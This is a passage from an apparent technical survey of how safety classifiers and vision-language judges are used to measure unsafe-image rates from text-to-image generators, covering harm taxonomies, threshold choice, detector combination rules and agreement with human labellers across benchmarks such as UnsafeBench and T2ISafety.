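When researchers disagree about a category, they can merge it into a broader one. Yuan and colleagues place self-harm under violence because the World Health Organization's definition of violence includes violence against oneself. They put ideological hate under "political" and other hateful images under "disturbing" because such images cause distress. They favor a short list because, they argue, a safety method with a separate part for every harm would become fragmented.

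*PromptGuard* also tested whether merging categories leaves a gap. On prompts about self-harm, Stable Diffusion 1.4 had an unsafe rate of 44.5%. *PromptGuard* reduced this to 14.5% with its four original categories and to 10.3% after the team added a fifth for self-harm. The four broad categories therefore accounted for most of the reduction. The measured rates are less certain because the study's default judge, the five-head classifier from *Unsafe Diffusion*, has no head for self-harm. It counted a self-harm image as unsafe only if another head, such as violent or disturbing, flagged it, so it could easily miss a quiet picture of someone preparing an overdose.

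When the classifiers already exist, researchers can instead map one taxonomy onto another by hand. For *UnsafeBench*, Qu and colleagues read each classifier's documentation and looked at its training data to decide which of the 11 categories it covered. For example, they matched "disturbing" in the five-head classifier to "shocking". They then tested each classifier only on the categories it covered. They assumed that GPT-4V covered all 11, because OpenAI had written the policy the categories came from.

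Such a mapping records what a classifier is supposed to detect, which may differ from what it flags. The *UnsafeBench* mapping lists Q16 as covering every category except sexual content and spam. Yet in the same research group's earlier study, *Unsafe Diffusion*, sexually explicit images were the largest unsafe theme among the images Q16 flagged.

*UnsafeBench* and *T2ISafety* allow only one label per image, unlike *Unsafe Diffusion*, so someone has to choose the predominant harm, which is difficult when the definitions overlap. In *UnsafeBench*, the definition of illegal activity includes drug use, the examples for self-harm include drug and alcohol abuse, and those for health include substance abuse. A picture of a man injecting heroin fits all three. A comparison of self-harm rates therefore partly reflects which category labellers tend to choose.

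### Stable Diffusion without the political category

Dropping a contested category altogether changes the safe ratio. Political images are the clearest candidate, because a picture of a politician or a ballot box is ordinary news material in most settings. The ranges below estimate the effect. They are not in *Unsafe Diffusion* but follow from its published category rates.

Let U be the unsafe rate with all five categories, P the political rate and S the sum of the other four category rates. The unsafe rate without the political category, W, lies between two limits:

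U − P ≤ W ≤ S

W equals the lower limit if no political image has a second flag, because all of them then become safe. It equals the upper limit if no image has more than one flag from the other four categories. For Stable Diffusion, U is 18.92%, P is 5.83% and S is 4.65 + 5.62 + 2.90 + 1.79 = 14.96%, so W is between 13.09% and 14.96%.

| Generator | Unsafe, all five categories | Political | Unsafe without political | Rank before and after |
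|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | 18.92% | 5.83% | 13.1–15.0% | 1st, 1st |
| DALL·E mini | 16.64% | 5.04% | 11.6–12.4% | 2nd, probably 3rd |
| Latent Diffusion | 15.53% | 3.21% | 12.3–12.7% | 3rd, probably 2nd |
| DALL·E 2 stand-in | 7.16% | 1.42% | 5.7–5.9% | 4th, 4th |

Stable Diffusion's safe ratio rises from 81% to between 85% and 87% for the same images. DALL·E mini and Latent Diffusion probably swap places in the ranking. Their ranges overlap slightly, but they would keep their old order only if nearly all of DALL·E mini's images with several flags were partly political and almost none of Latent Diffusion's were.

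The effect on the estimates for training data is much larger. Qu and colleagues also ran their classifier on samples of the images used to train the four generators and estimated that 3.46% to 5.80% were unsafe. Most of these were political images, such as pictures of politicians and protests. Without that category, the estimate falls to about 1.3% to 2.3%.

This calculation leaves the political prompts in the test. A new evaluation without the category would probably drop them, which would change the denominator and could change the rates again.

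*PromptGuard* shows how results can change when classifiers treat political content differently. Yuan and colleagues scored images from political prompts with both the five-head classifier and LlavaGuard, which has no political category. With the five-head classifier, Stable Diffusion 2.1 had a slightly higher unsafe rate than version 1.4 (38.8% against 36.2%). With LlavaGuard, its rate was clearly lower (13.7% against 21.8%). The strong setting of Safe Latent Diffusion, a safety method by Schramowski and colleagues, barely lowered version 1.4's unsafe rate on the five-head classifier (to 35.7%) but more than halved it on LlavaGuard (to 9.3%).

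The two judges also differ in training data and design, so the taxonomy may not explain the whole gap. But Yuan and colleagues' conclusion that existing safety methods neglect political content depends heavily on the first judge. Most of those methods work reasonably well on these prompts if the evaluator does not consider a politician's portrait harmful.

### Changing the guideline and keeping the image

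Evaluators can also address the dispute by giving a vision-language judge their own guidelines, but this works only if the judge follows them. *UnsafeBench* provides weak evidence that it does, since including definitions of the harms in the prompt raised GPT-4V's F1. Each prompt defined only the category under test, so GPT-4V never had to apply the whole policy at once. The correct answers also stayed the same throughout, so the test shows that definitions brought the model closer to one set of labels, but not how it would respond to a different policy.

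Helff and colleagues changed the correct answers by editing the policy to allow the category that an image violated. Their policy exception score is the harmonic mean of a judge's policy exception rate on these cases and its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on unsafe images and on safe ones). One can calculate from the published scores how often each judge flagged the content before and after the policy allowed it.

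| Judge | Flagged when forbidden | Flagged when allowed | Policy exception score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LlavaGuard, 7 billion parameters | 91% | 11% | 89.9 |
| GPT-4o | 56% | 18% | 77.3 |
| ImageGuard | 83% | 83% | 27.0 |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | 0.6% | 0% | 66.9 |
| Hypothetical judge that passes everything | 0% | 0% | 66.7 |

LlavaGuard and GPT-4o both responded to the edits. ImageGuard flagged the same share of images with and without them, so the edits apparently had no effect on it. Llama Guard 3 Vision scored 66.9 while flagging almost nothing, because every edit in this test turns an unsafe image into a safe one, and a judge that always answers "safe" gets all of those cases right. The score is therefore informative only alongside recall. The test also does not measure whether a judge would become stricter on request.

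In *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026) took unsafe images from LlavaGuard's test set and used an image editor to make a harmless version of each, for instance by turning a weapon into a camera. People then labelled 62 such pairs under five policies. The share of these images labelled safe was 100% under the loosest policy, which permits all expression, and 41% under the strictest, which forbids even a kiss. The team made these two policies deliberately odd so that a judge could not guess the rules from common sense.

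Piao and colleagues report that judges trained on a single policy did well under that policy and much worse under others. Some also lost part of their general ability to follow instructions. To address this, the researchers first train a model to describe unsafe content without judging it, then reward it for correct verdicts under a stated policy.

*PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a larger test with 265 images and 28 policies. Each policy combines one of seven risks, such as nudity or regulated goods, with a setting. For example, a policy for medical education allows nudity in a medical context, while one for families forbids it everywhere. Each question pairs an image with seven policies, one per risk, and the image is unsafe if any of them forbids it. Each image appears with seven to eight different sets of policies on average, and for 262 of the 265 images the correct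 answer is "safe" under some sets and "unsafe" under others.

The team had three vision-language models record facts about each image, such as whether it shows a real weapon or a medical setting, and settled disagreements by majority vote. Fixed rules then turned the facts into a verdict for each policy, so people did not label each combination of image and policy. The team can trace every change of verdict to a specific rule, but an error in the recorded facts affects every verdict that depends on it. As a check, people answered the same questions without seeing the verdicts and matched them 89% of the time.

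Besides accuracy, Song and colleagues report a policy-shift score, which gives a judge credit only when it correctly handles a change in an image's verdict from one policy to another. Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored 50.6 out of 100, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 45.5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 18.8. Dedicated safety judges did far worse, with ShieldGemma 2 scoring 4.5 and Llama Guard 4 scoring 1.6. Both were built around fixed sets of policies, so they were not designed for this task. But a model that Piao and colleagues trained specifically to follow changing policies scored only 4.0.

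The usual accuracy measures can hide this failure. A small general model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, had a respectable F1 of 61.0 but a policy-shift score of 2.4. Its accuracy was 50.9%, so it probably flagged most images under every policy. If half the correct answers are "unsafe", a judge that flags everything has an F1 of 66.7.

The judge that Song and colleagues trained scored 72.1. They showed it pairs of questions with the same image, one under a policy that forbids the content and one under a policy that allows it, and penalised it unless its score for "unsafe" was clearly higher in the first case. Its accuracy was 86.3% on policies like those in its training data but only 69.9% on new ones, where Gemini 3 Flash reached 78.3%. An evaluator with an unusual guideline therefore cannot rely on a judge's published accuracy, even if the judge was trained to adapt. Letting a model reason before it answers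 also helps. It raised one Qwen model's policy-shift score from 18.6 to 29.8, but multiplied the time per image by about 110.

### How far people agree

Labellers disagree even when they read the same guideline. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.49 for the 800 images in *Unsafe Diffusion* and 0.47 for the 12,932 images in *UnsafeBench*, which had longer definitions. If the first value refers to the choice between safe and unsafe, two labellers disagreed on roughly one image in five. For *UnsafeBench*, which also had a "not applicable" label for blurred or unreadable images, a similar estimate is one in three.

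The kappa of 0.74 from deriving the five categories is higher, but that task was easier. The two researchers had agreed on a list of codes beforehand, and the 160 images were typical members of their clusters. The 800 images were a random sample and included borderline cases.

More specific rules may reduce disagreement. The policies in the test by Song and colleagues spell out exceptions that a phrase like "disturbing content" leaves to the labeller. People matched the rule-based verdicts 89% of the time, which corresponds to a kappa of about 0.78 if half the verdicts are "unsafe". This is only a rough indication, because it compares people with a set of rules, not with one another.

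The final labels don't show most of this uncertainty. *Unsafe Diffusion* counts an image as unsafe whether two or all three labellers called it unsafe. *UnsafeBench* and *T2ISafety* bring in a third labeller when the first two disagree and then take a majority vote. *UnsafeBench* also discarded the 2,786 images labelled "not applicable", including more than a quarter of its AI-generated ones, although a judge in a real evaluation has to score such images too.

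Kappa also doesn't measure whether a different group of people would agree with the labels. In both studies by Qu and colleagues, three of the researchers did all the labelling, to avoid exposing outsiders to disturbing material. Qu and colleagues acknowledge that manual labelling may introduce bias. Three people from one research group may share a view of what is political or obscene that people of another age, religion or country would reject, so their kappa could be high even if their labels are unrepresentative. To detect this, a study would need to recruit many labellers from each group and report each group's labels separately, because a majority vote across all labellers would favour the largest group.

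### Fixed lists, local rules and the law

A fixed taxonomy makes results comparable. Li and colleagues scored more than a dozen generators with one list and one judge, so the differences between the scores cannot come from the definitions. A fixed list also stops an evaluator from choosing the guideline that makes a product look safest. For example, dropping the politics category would have improved the score of every generator in *Unsafe Diffusion*.

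Song and colleagues argue, by contrast, that whether an image is acceptable depends on the policy in force, so giving each image a single label is a mistake. Helff and colleagues take a middle position. They offer their nine categories as a general default, much like a body of law, and expect users to edit them. They give the example of cannabis, which is legal in some countries but not others.

A company that has to apply its own rules can hardly avoid the adjustable approach. For research, the low policy-shift scores are a reason for caution, because changing the guideline may leave the judge's answers unchanged or alter them in unintended ways. Publishing the category flags for each image would help in both cases. A reader could then remove a contested category and calculate the exact result, whereas the published rates in *Unsafe Diffusion* allow only a range. Adding a category would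 still require judging the images again.

None of these harm categories is a legal definition. "Illegal activity" in *UnsafeBench* refers to what a picture shows, and a picture of a burglary is usually lawful to make and keep. Other images are themselves illegal, most clearly sexual images of children. *UnsafeBench* lists such material among its examples of "illegal activity", but Qu and colleagues state that their data set contains no images that are illegal to view or own. A classifier's score on that category therefore doesn't measure how well it detects such images.

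The privacy tasks in *T2ISafety* include copyright and trademark infringement, but whether a picture of a cartoon character infringes anyone's rights depends on licences, how someone uses the picture and the country. A judge that sees only the image can recognise the character, and the benchmark counts a recognisable character as a violation.

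## Choosing thresholds and combining detectors

Two evaluators who use the same categories and guideline can still report different safe ratios for the same images if they set different thresholds or combine the outputs of several heads or detectors differently. The effects of both choices follow largely from arithmetic, and the settings reported in papers show how much the choices vary in practice.

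### Moving one threshold

Suppose a violence head scores 1,000 images, 100 of which are violent. In this invented example, the head gives only five different scores, which keeps the arithmetic short.

| Score | Images | Violent images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 700 | 7 |
| 0.10 | 150 | 15 |
| 0.30 | 80 | 24 |
| 0.60 | 30 | 18 |
| 0.90 | 40 | 36 |

This head is calibrated. For example, 24 (30%) of the 80 images with a score of 0.30 are violent. A higher threshold gives fewer false positives and more misses. The last two columns give a weighted total of the errors, with each false positive counting as 1.

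| Threshold | False positives | Misses | Reported violent rate | Cost if a miss costs 1 | Cost if a miss costs 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 207 | 7 | 30% | 214 | 235 |
| 0.20 | 72 | 22 | 15% | 94 | 160 |
| 0.50 | 16 | 46 | 7% | 62 | 200 |
| 0.80 | 4 | 64 | 4% | 68 | 260 |

Depending on the threshold, an evaluator would report a safe ratio anywhere from 70% to 96%. The true figure is 90%.

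### The threshold with the lowest cost

Let a false positive cost a and a miss cost b. An image with a calibrated score s is safe with probability 1 − s, so flagging it costs (1 − s)a on average. Passing it costs sb. Flagging is cheaper when (1 − s)a < sb, which rearranges to:

s > a ÷ (a + b)

If the two errors are equally bad, the best threshold is 0.5. If a miss is four times as bad as a false positive, the best threshold is 1 ÷ (1 + 4) = 0.2. These thresholds have the lowest totals in the two cost columns.

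The threshold with the lowest total penalty for errors can still give the wrong unsafe rate. In the example, a threshold of 0.5 gives 7% and a threshold of 0.2 gives 15%, while the true rate is 10%. The reported rate is correct only when there are as many false positives as misses. An evaluator with calibrated scores could avoid this problem by averaging the scores instead of applying a threshold. The mean of the 1,000 scores in the example is 0.10, which is the true rate.

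Real judges also trade one error for the other. On the hate category of *UnsafeBench*, Qu and colleagues found that Q16 wrongly flagged 16.6% of safe images and missed 30.6% of hateful ones, while GPT-4V wrongly flagged 42.5% and missed 14.4%. If 20% of an evaluator's images were hateful, Q16 would flag about 27% of all the images as hateful and GPT-4V about 51%. With that mix, GPT-4V would be the better choice only if a miss were more than about 6.4 times as bad as a false positive.

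### Scores that are not probabilities

The cost formula works only for calibrated scores, and many scores are not calibrated. A user in the forum thread *Category Scores from Moderation OpenAI API* quotes a warning from OpenAI's documentation that the service's scores "should not be interpreted as probabilities".

The five heads from *Unsafe Diffusion* are a case in point, because training on balanced batches inflated their scores for rare categories. If a head fitted those batches perfectly, its score s would translate into real odds as follows, where π is the category's true share of the images:

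real odds = s ÷ (1 − s) × π ÷ (1 − π)

At a score of 0.5 the first factor is 1, so the real probability is π, which is 4.4% for the hateful head. A threshold of 0.5 is therefore optimal for that head only if a miss is about 22 times as bad as a false positive. For disturbing images, which make up 8.5% of the sample, the same threshold is optimal only if a miss is about 11 times as bad.

These ratios depend on how rare each category is, not on how harmful it is. An evaluator who considers both errors equally bad would need a threshold of about 0.96 for the hateful head and 0.92 for the disturbing one. Heads may also need different thresholds because missing a nude image can matter more than missing an image of a politician. Since π depends on the prompts, a threshold that suits one prompt set may be wrong for another.

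A vision-language judge has a threshold even if it answers only in words. If it always picks the likelier of "yes" and "no", it says "yes" whenever the probability of "yes" relative to "no" exceeds 0.5. An evaluator who can read the numbers behind the two words, m for "yes" and n for "no", can set another threshold t by flagging the image when:

m − n > ln(t ÷ (1 − t))

For t = 0.2, the right-hand side is −1.39. An evaluator who sees only the final word cannot adjust the threshold this way.

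### Five heads and one label

Under the any-category rule, one false alarm from any head makes a safe image count as unsafe. Suppose each of k heads wrongly flags a share α of safe images and their errors are independent. All k heads then pass a safe image with probability (1 − α)^k, so the combined false-positive rate is:

1 − (1 − α)^k

If five heads each wrongly flag 2% of safe images and their errors are independent, together they flag 1 − 0.98^5 = 9.6% of safe images. Eleven heads, one for each category in *UnsafeBench*, would flag 19.9%. To keep the combined rate at 2%, each of five heads could wrongly flag only 0.4% of safe images, so the heads would need higher thresholds and would miss more unsafe images.

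The rule barely raises recall when an image contains only one harm. If the violence head catches 80% of violent images, accidental flags from the other four heads raise the total to 81.6%. The rule helps much more when an image contains two harms, catching about 96% of such images if each of the two relevant heads has a recall of 80%.

In practice, the heads' errors are unlikely to be independent. If five heads each wrongly flag 2% of safe images, the combined false-positive rate is 2% if they all err on the same images and 10% if no two err on the same image. Heads that share an encoder probably fall between these limits, because a picture of spilled red paint could trigger both the violent and the disturbing head. Suppose 5% of safe images are confusing in this way and each head wrongly flags 30% of them. To keep its overall rate at 2%, each head must flag about 0.5% of the other safe images.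 If errors are independent within each of these two groups, the combined rate is 6.6%.

Separate heads can make errors on the same picture, even though Hive describes their scores as "not correlated in and of themselves", so an evaluator has to measure the combined false-positive rate directly on labelled images. That rate was about 4.5% on the test images in *Unsafe Diffusion*, so the heads' average individual rate could have been anywhere from 0.9% (if they shared no errors) to 4.5% (if they shared all of them).

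The any-category rule can also miss an image that gets a modest score from every head. Suppose an image has a calibrated score of 0.2 in each of five categories, and the five harms are independent given the heads' inputs. The chance that it contains at least one of them is 1 − 0.8^5 = 67%, yet no head flags it at a threshold of 0.5.

### NudeNet with three lists of body parts

An evaluator who uses NudeNet chooses which body parts to count as well as a threshold. Schramowski and colleagues counted only exposed genitalia when they tested Safe Latent Diffusion. *Beyond the Safety Tax* (Meng, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tested an add-on that steers Stable Diffusion away from unsafe content. It counted genitalia, breasts and buttocks, with a threshold of 0.7 to limit false positives. *AEGIS* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a different defence and used nine labels, including male breasts,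 feet, armpits and belly, with a threshold of 0.5.

Huang and colleagues published the number of detections for each label on nudity prompts from I2P. The table uses these counts to apply shorter label lists to the same images. It covers two versions of Stable Diffusion, and version 1.4 with each of two defences: ESD, which fine-tunes the model to remove a concept, and the medium setting of Safe Latent Diffusion.

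| Labels counted | Version 1.4 | Version 2.1 | 1.4 with ESD | 1.4 with Safe Latent Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genitalia | 18 | 6 | 15 | 2 |
| Genitalia, female breasts, buttocks | 148 | 76 | 97 | 78 |
| All nine | 313 | 219 | 198 | 191 |

Nearly half of the 313 detections for version 1.4 were bellies, feet or armpits, which also appear in ordinary pictures of swimmers and athletes. How much safer version 2.1 looks depends on which labels are counted. It has 67% fewer detections than version 1.4 when only genitalia are counted, but 30% fewer with all nine labels. ESD and Safe Latent Diffusion seem equally good with all nine labels, although ESD left 15 detections of genitalia and Safe Latent Diffusion left only two.

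These are counts of detections, and one nude figure can produce several, so they do not convert directly into unsafe rates. They all use a cut-off of 0.5. The cut-off of 0.7 used by Meng and colleagues would drop the less certain detections.

The rates from the three studies are therefore not comparable. On the same images, a longer list can only raise the rate, and a higher cut-off can only lower it. Meng and colleagues reported 27% for Stable Diffusion 1.4 on the whole of I2P, while Schramowski and colleagues reported 39% with a shorter list. Both teams combined NudeNet with Q16, so the lower rate must be due to the cut-off, Q16 or the generated images. Meng and colleagues also give two different I2P rates for version 2.1, 24% in one table and 14.82% in another, so some part of the set-up must have changed between them.

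### Unsafe if Q16 or NudeNet flags it

Qu and colleagues say that researchers commonly call an image unsafe if either Q16 or NudeNet flags it. NudeNet catches sexual images that Q16 misses. Requiring both flags would miss most violent images, because NudeNet detects only nudity.

The pair's false-positive rate is at least that of the worse detector and at most the sum of the two detectors' rates. If Q16 wrongly flagged 10% of safe images and NudeNet 5%, the pair would wrongly flag between 10% and 15%.

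The pair had an F1 of 0.665 on the *UnsafeBench* categories it covers. F1 alone is not enough to tell whether the pair overstates or understates the unsafe rate. A precision of 0.55 and a recall of 0.84 would give this F1 and a reported rate about 1.5 times the true one. Swapping the two values would give the same F1 but a reported rate about two-thirds of the true one. The pair is more likely to overstate the rate than either detector alone, because a second detector can add flags but never remove them.

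Meng and colleagues found such an overstatement when they tested their add-on with SneakyPrompt, an attack that rewrites prompts to get past filters. The rule gave an unsafe rate of 9%, but the team found no unsafe images when it inspected them by hand. The team's explanation is that Q16 flags borderline safe images. Although the team was checking its own method, this explanation fits the earlier evidence about Q16. In their limitations section, they advise readers to treat absolute unsafe rates with caution.

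Papers that use the same rule can still differ in their settings. *When Safety Collides*, a study of safety methods that target several harms at once, counts any exposed element that NudeNet scores above 0.5 and reports 44.9% for Stable Diffusion 1.5 on I2P. Besides using a different model version, it sets the guidance scale, which controls how closely the generator follows the prompt, to 10 for this test instead of the 7.5 in its main experiments.

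Using a single head gives a narrower measure. Huang and colleagues used only the violent head from *Unsafe Diffusion*, at a threshold of 0.5, and found a violence rate of 13% for Stable Diffusion 1.4 on violence prompts from I2P. Meng and colleagues found that 32% of images were flagged by Q16 or NudeNet, even though Huang's team had selected prompts especially likely to produce inappropriate images. Q16 also flags disturbing or hateful images that contain no violence, which probably explains part of the difference.

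Taking a majority vote among several judges for the same harm can reduce both missed cases and false positives. If three independent judges each have a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 10%, their majority vote has a recall of 89.6% and a false-positive rate of 2.8%. The improvement is smaller when the judges make the same errors. When Qu and colleagues took a majority vote over their three GPT-4V prompts, the F1 was 0.709, no better than with the best single prompt.

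### Graded answers cut to yes or no

*Keep It CALM* (Park, Lee and Shim, 2026) tests a safety method for image generators, using the vision-language model Qwen3-VL as the judge. Qwen3-VL scores an image 0 if it contains no meaningful evidence of a harm, 1 for "weak, ambiguous, symbolic, or contextual evidence" and 2 for clear or explicit evidence. Park and colleagues count images that score 1 or 2 as harmful.

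The wording of the questions makes it even easier for an image to count as harmful. The questions cover any harm that an image shows, suggests or implies, and the examples include lingerie under sexual content, arrests under illegal activity and police force under violence. A news photograph of an arrest could therefore count as both illegal activity and violence.

The team reports an unsafe rate of 37.8% for unprotected Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 15.9% with its method, on 379 prompts from I2P. Both figures are averages of seven category rates. If the judge checked every image for all seven harms, the share of images with at least one harm is at least as high as the highest category rate, and so at least as high as the average.

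Suppose a judge scores 70 images as 0 (safe), 18 as 1 (ambiguous) and 12 as 2 (explicit). The safe ratio is 70% if ambiguous images count as harmful and 88% if they don't. The threshold also affects which improvements show up in the ratio. If a safety method made all 12 explicit images ambiguous, the first ratio would stay at 70% while the second would rise to 100%.

Park and colleagues repeated the test with a second judge, Gemma 3. Their method still had the lowest average rate, though another method came close. The result is therefore less likely to depend on one model's quirks, but the choice of cutoff needs a separate test. Publishing the number of 0s, 1s and 2s would let readers calculate the rate with either cutoff.

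### Thresholds that companies recommend

Hive suggests a starting threshold of 0.90 for any class, flagging images that score above it. For the best results, it recommends analysing thresholds on a natural sample of the customer's own data. According to Hive's *Customize Thresholds for Model Classifications*, its moderation dashboard by default sends images that score between 0.7 and 0.9 in certain classes to human reviewers. An evaluator without reviewers has to count this band as either safe or unsafe.

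A high threshold can also miss images when a head splits its score across several unsafe classes. The scores within each Hive head add up to 1, and Hive's main head for sexual content has the classes explicit, suggestive and clean. An image might score 0.48 for explicit, 0.47 for suggestive and 0.05 for clean. Neither of the first two scores reaches 0.90, so the image passes despite its low clean score. Adding the explicit and suggestive scores before applying the threshold avoids this problem.

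Other companies also leave the final choice to the customer. Sightengine's *Images and Videos* documentation advises adapting thresholds to the customer's use and tolerance for errors. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, suggests that customers try several values on their own data and warns that a higher minimum confidence may leave some inappropriate content untagged. Unitary's *How to select thresholds* describes a method that needs no labelled data, in which the customer sorts images by their score for one class, looks through them from the highest score down and picks a suitable cut-off. Unitary also offers default thresholds, but it set them on internal data that may not resemble the customer's.

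This advice is meant for moderation, and a threshold that suits a product can make a generator look safer than it is in a study. In the invented violence example, a threshold of 0.8 produced only four false positives, but it gave a violent rate of 4% instead of 10%.

Researchers have used NudeNet with cut-offs of 0.5 (*AEGIS*), 0.6 (*SHIFT*), 0.7 (*Beyond the Safety Tax*) and 0.8 (*Example-Based Spatial Guidance*). Reporting the safe ratio at all four would take almost no extra computation, because the detector has already produced the scores. Readers could then see whether one generator has a higher safe ratio than another at every cut-off.

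### What a paper has to disclose

To reproduce a threshold, a reader needs the detector's name and version, every label that counts, the cut-off for each label and the rule for combining detectors. Huang and colleagues list NudeNet's exact label names and the cut-off. Meng and colleagues' description, "exposed genitalia, breasts, and buttocks", does not specify whether male breasts count. Including them would raise the middle count for Stable Diffusion 1.4 in the table above from 148 to 166.

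For a vision-language judge, the paper also has to give the full question, the answer scale, the threshold for counting an answer as unsafe, and how unclear replies were handled. In *UnsafeBench*, about 0.1% of the vision-language models' answers were unclear, and Qu and colleagues randomly labeled these safe or unsafe. Random labeling has little effect on the results at that rate, but it would matter if 10% of answers were unclear.

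The paper should also explain how the team chose the threshold and on which images. A team that tries several values on its final test images can pick the one that makes its method look best. Releasing the raw scores for every image would let readers check for this and apply their own thresholds.

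## Tests of classifiers against human labels

A paper that discloses its threshold and detector settings lets others reproduce its safe ratio, but the ratio can still be wrong. The best check is to compare the classifier's labels with human labels on images that the classifier's developers did not choose. Classifiers usually do much worse on these images than on their developers' own test sets.

### Eight classifiers on UnsafeBench

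The best-known comparison is *UnsafeBench* (2024). Qu and colleagues used 158 keywords covering the 11 categories of the old DALL·E policy to search LAION-5B, a huge collection of web images, and Lexica, a source of generated images. After labelling, they kept 5,060 web images and 5,086 generated ones. The labellers, who agreed only moderately with one another, judged 4,048 of these 10,146 images (40%) unsafe.

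The team tested five conventional classifiers: Q16, the five heads from *Unsafe Diffusion*, the Stable Diffusion filter, NudeNet, and LAION's NSFW Detector, which adds a small network to CLIP to find sexual content. They also tested three general vision-language models, GPT-4V and the open models LLaVA and InstructBLIP. The table gives F1 for the classifiers that cover several categories, and a dash marks a category that a classifier is not meant to cover.

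| Category | Q16 | Five heads | LLaVA | InstructBLIP | GPT-4V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | – | 0.757 | 0.780 | 0.777 | 0.847 |
| Shocking | 0.784 | 0.749 | 0.800 | 0.697 | 0.839 |
| Political | 0.482 | 0.600 | 0.266 | 0.660 | 0.780 |
| Illegal activity | 0.571 | – | 0.519 | 0.687 | 0.780 |
| Violence | 0.648 | 0.426 | 0.550 | 0.615 | 0.738 |
| Harassment | 0.475 | – | 0.189 | 0.368 | 0.681 |
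| Deception | 0.652 | – | 0.332 | 0.506 | 0.673 |
| Self-harm | 0.483 | – | 0.590 | 0.333 | 0.590 |
| Spam | – | – | 0.054 | 0.490 | 0.537 |
| Health | 0.498 | – | 0.575 | 0.545 | 0.492 |
| Hate | 0.533 | 0.292 | 0.210 | 0.270 | 0.423 |

On sexual content, the Stable Diffusion filter scored 0.785, the NSFW Detector 0.738 and NudeNet 0.624. NudeNet, which many papers use to measure nudity, scored lowest of the seven classifiers that cover sexual content. GPT-4V had the best score in eight categories and tied for the best on self-harm.

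The five-head classifier did well on sexual and shocking images and badly on hateful ones. It was trained on only about 21 hateful images, and *UnsafeBench* defines hate partly through symbols such as swastikas and Confederate flags. Larger models had trouble with symbols too. Q16 and GPT-4V labeled the same 58 hateful images safe, including tattooed swastikas and the antisemitic Happy Merchant caricature.

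The low scores for hate also have a statistical cause. The error rates given earlier for Q16 and GPT-4V on this category match their published F1 scores only if about 16% of the images in the hate test were hateful. At that share, flagging every image would give an F1 of about 0.28, barely below the five heads' score of 0.292. If half the images had been hateful, the same error rates would have given Q16 and GPT-4V an F1 of about 0.75 each. Part of the gap between hate and sexual content may therefore come from the share of unsafe images in each test rather than from the classifiers.

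### Web images and generated images

Most of the conventional classifiers were trained on photographs, while the five heads were trained only on generated images. *UnsafeBench* reports that the two groups have opposite weaknesses.

| Classifier | Category | F1 on web images | F1 on generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion filter | sexual | 0.833 | 0.727 |
| NSFW Detector | sexual | 0.783 | 0.678 |
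| NudeNet | sexual | 0.650 | 0.596 |
| Q16 | violence | 0.693 | 0.612 |
| Five heads | sexual | 0.692 | 0.815 |
| Five heads | violence | 0.247 | 0.533 |
| Five heads | political | 0.209 | 0.744 |

To find the cause, Qu and colleagues sorted the sexual images that the first three classifiers had missed into clusters of similar images. Two of the four clusters of generated images showed nudity in an artistic style, and the other two contained grids of several small pictures in one image. The classifiers rarely missed realistic nudity from the web.

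The team then tested the effects of artistic style and grid layout directly. It took 40 realistic web images, 20 sexual and 20 violent, that the classifiers had recognised correctly. It used Stable Diffusion to repaint each image as an oil painting at six strengths, and also turned each one into grids of 4, 9 and 16 small pictures. People removed the cases in which repainting had changed the content, which left 17 originals with 153 variants. NudeNet, the NSFW Detector and Q16 generally made more mistakes as the painting style grew stronger and as the grids held more pictures.

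The classifiers had labelled all 17 originals correctly, so their accuracy could only fall. The decline with increasing strength is better evidence of an effect than the fall alone, but 17 originals are too few to measure its size.

The explanation is plausible. A classifier trained only on photographs of nudity can learn to rely on features such as skin texture and natural light, which an oil painting lacks. In a grid, each picture covers a small part of the image, so the classifier receives less detail. Image noise is a less likely cause. The generated images in *UnsafeBench* were noisier on average, but when the team added weak random noise to images that the conventional classifiers had labelled correctly, at least 99.9% of the labels stayed the same.

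However, training data cannot explain every difference. Q16 was also trained on photographs, yet its F1 was higher on generated images than on web images for both shocking content (0.836 versus 0.630) and health (0.615 versus 0.144). The share of unsafe images within a category may differ between the two sources, and that alone would change F1.

A detector trained on photographs is still likely to miss some stylised content in generated images. These misses can distort both the overall safe ratio and comparisons between generators. If one generator produces nude photographs and another produces equally explicit paintings, the safe ratio measured with NudeNet may be higher for the second.

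### The five heads away from home

In *T2ISafety*, Li and colleagues ran a wider set of judges on three collections from other teams: the *Unsafe Diffusion* images, the test set of *UnsafeBench*, and the Socio-Moral Image Database (SMID), the photographs used to train Q16. The last row of the table, which is not in the paper, follows from the share of unsafe images in each collection.

| Judge | *Unsafe Diffusion* | *UnsafeBench* | SMID |
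|---|---|---|---|
| Five heads | 0.942 | 0.500 | 0.175 |
| Stable Diffusion filter | 0.358 | 0.320 | 0.263 |
| LlavaGuard | 0.530 | 0.537 | 0.666 |
| GPT-4o | 0.625 | 0.555 | 0.521 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.489 | 0.534 | 0.644 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.379 | 0.358 | 0.421 |
| ImageGuard | 0.689 | 0.683 | 0.704 |
| Hypothetical judge that flags everything | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.73 |

The first figure for the five heads almost certainly includes their training images. *T2ISafety* copies another judge's scores from *UnsafeBench*, and the copied score in the *Unsafe Diffusion* column matches a result that Qu and colleagues obtained on all 800 labelled images. The five heads were trained on 480 of those images. If they labelled those 480 perfectly and made about 30 errors on the other 320, as in their builders' own test, their F1 over all 800 would be about 0.93. The builders' figure of 0.82 on the 320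 test images is therefore a fairer baseline, and the drop from it to 0.500 on *UnsafeBench* is smaller than the drop that appears in the table.

The paper also mixes two ways of calculating F1. For most judges it gives the F1 for unsafe images, but the copied scores are averages of the F1 for unsafe images and the F1 for safe ones. ImageGuard's score on *UnsafeBench* is 0.683 by the first method and 0.777 by the second. The five heads' score on SMID cannot be an average, because even a judge that called every SMID image safe would average 0.30, and theirs is 0.175. A score of 0.175 implies that the classifier flagged only about one in ten of the photographs that counted as unsafe.

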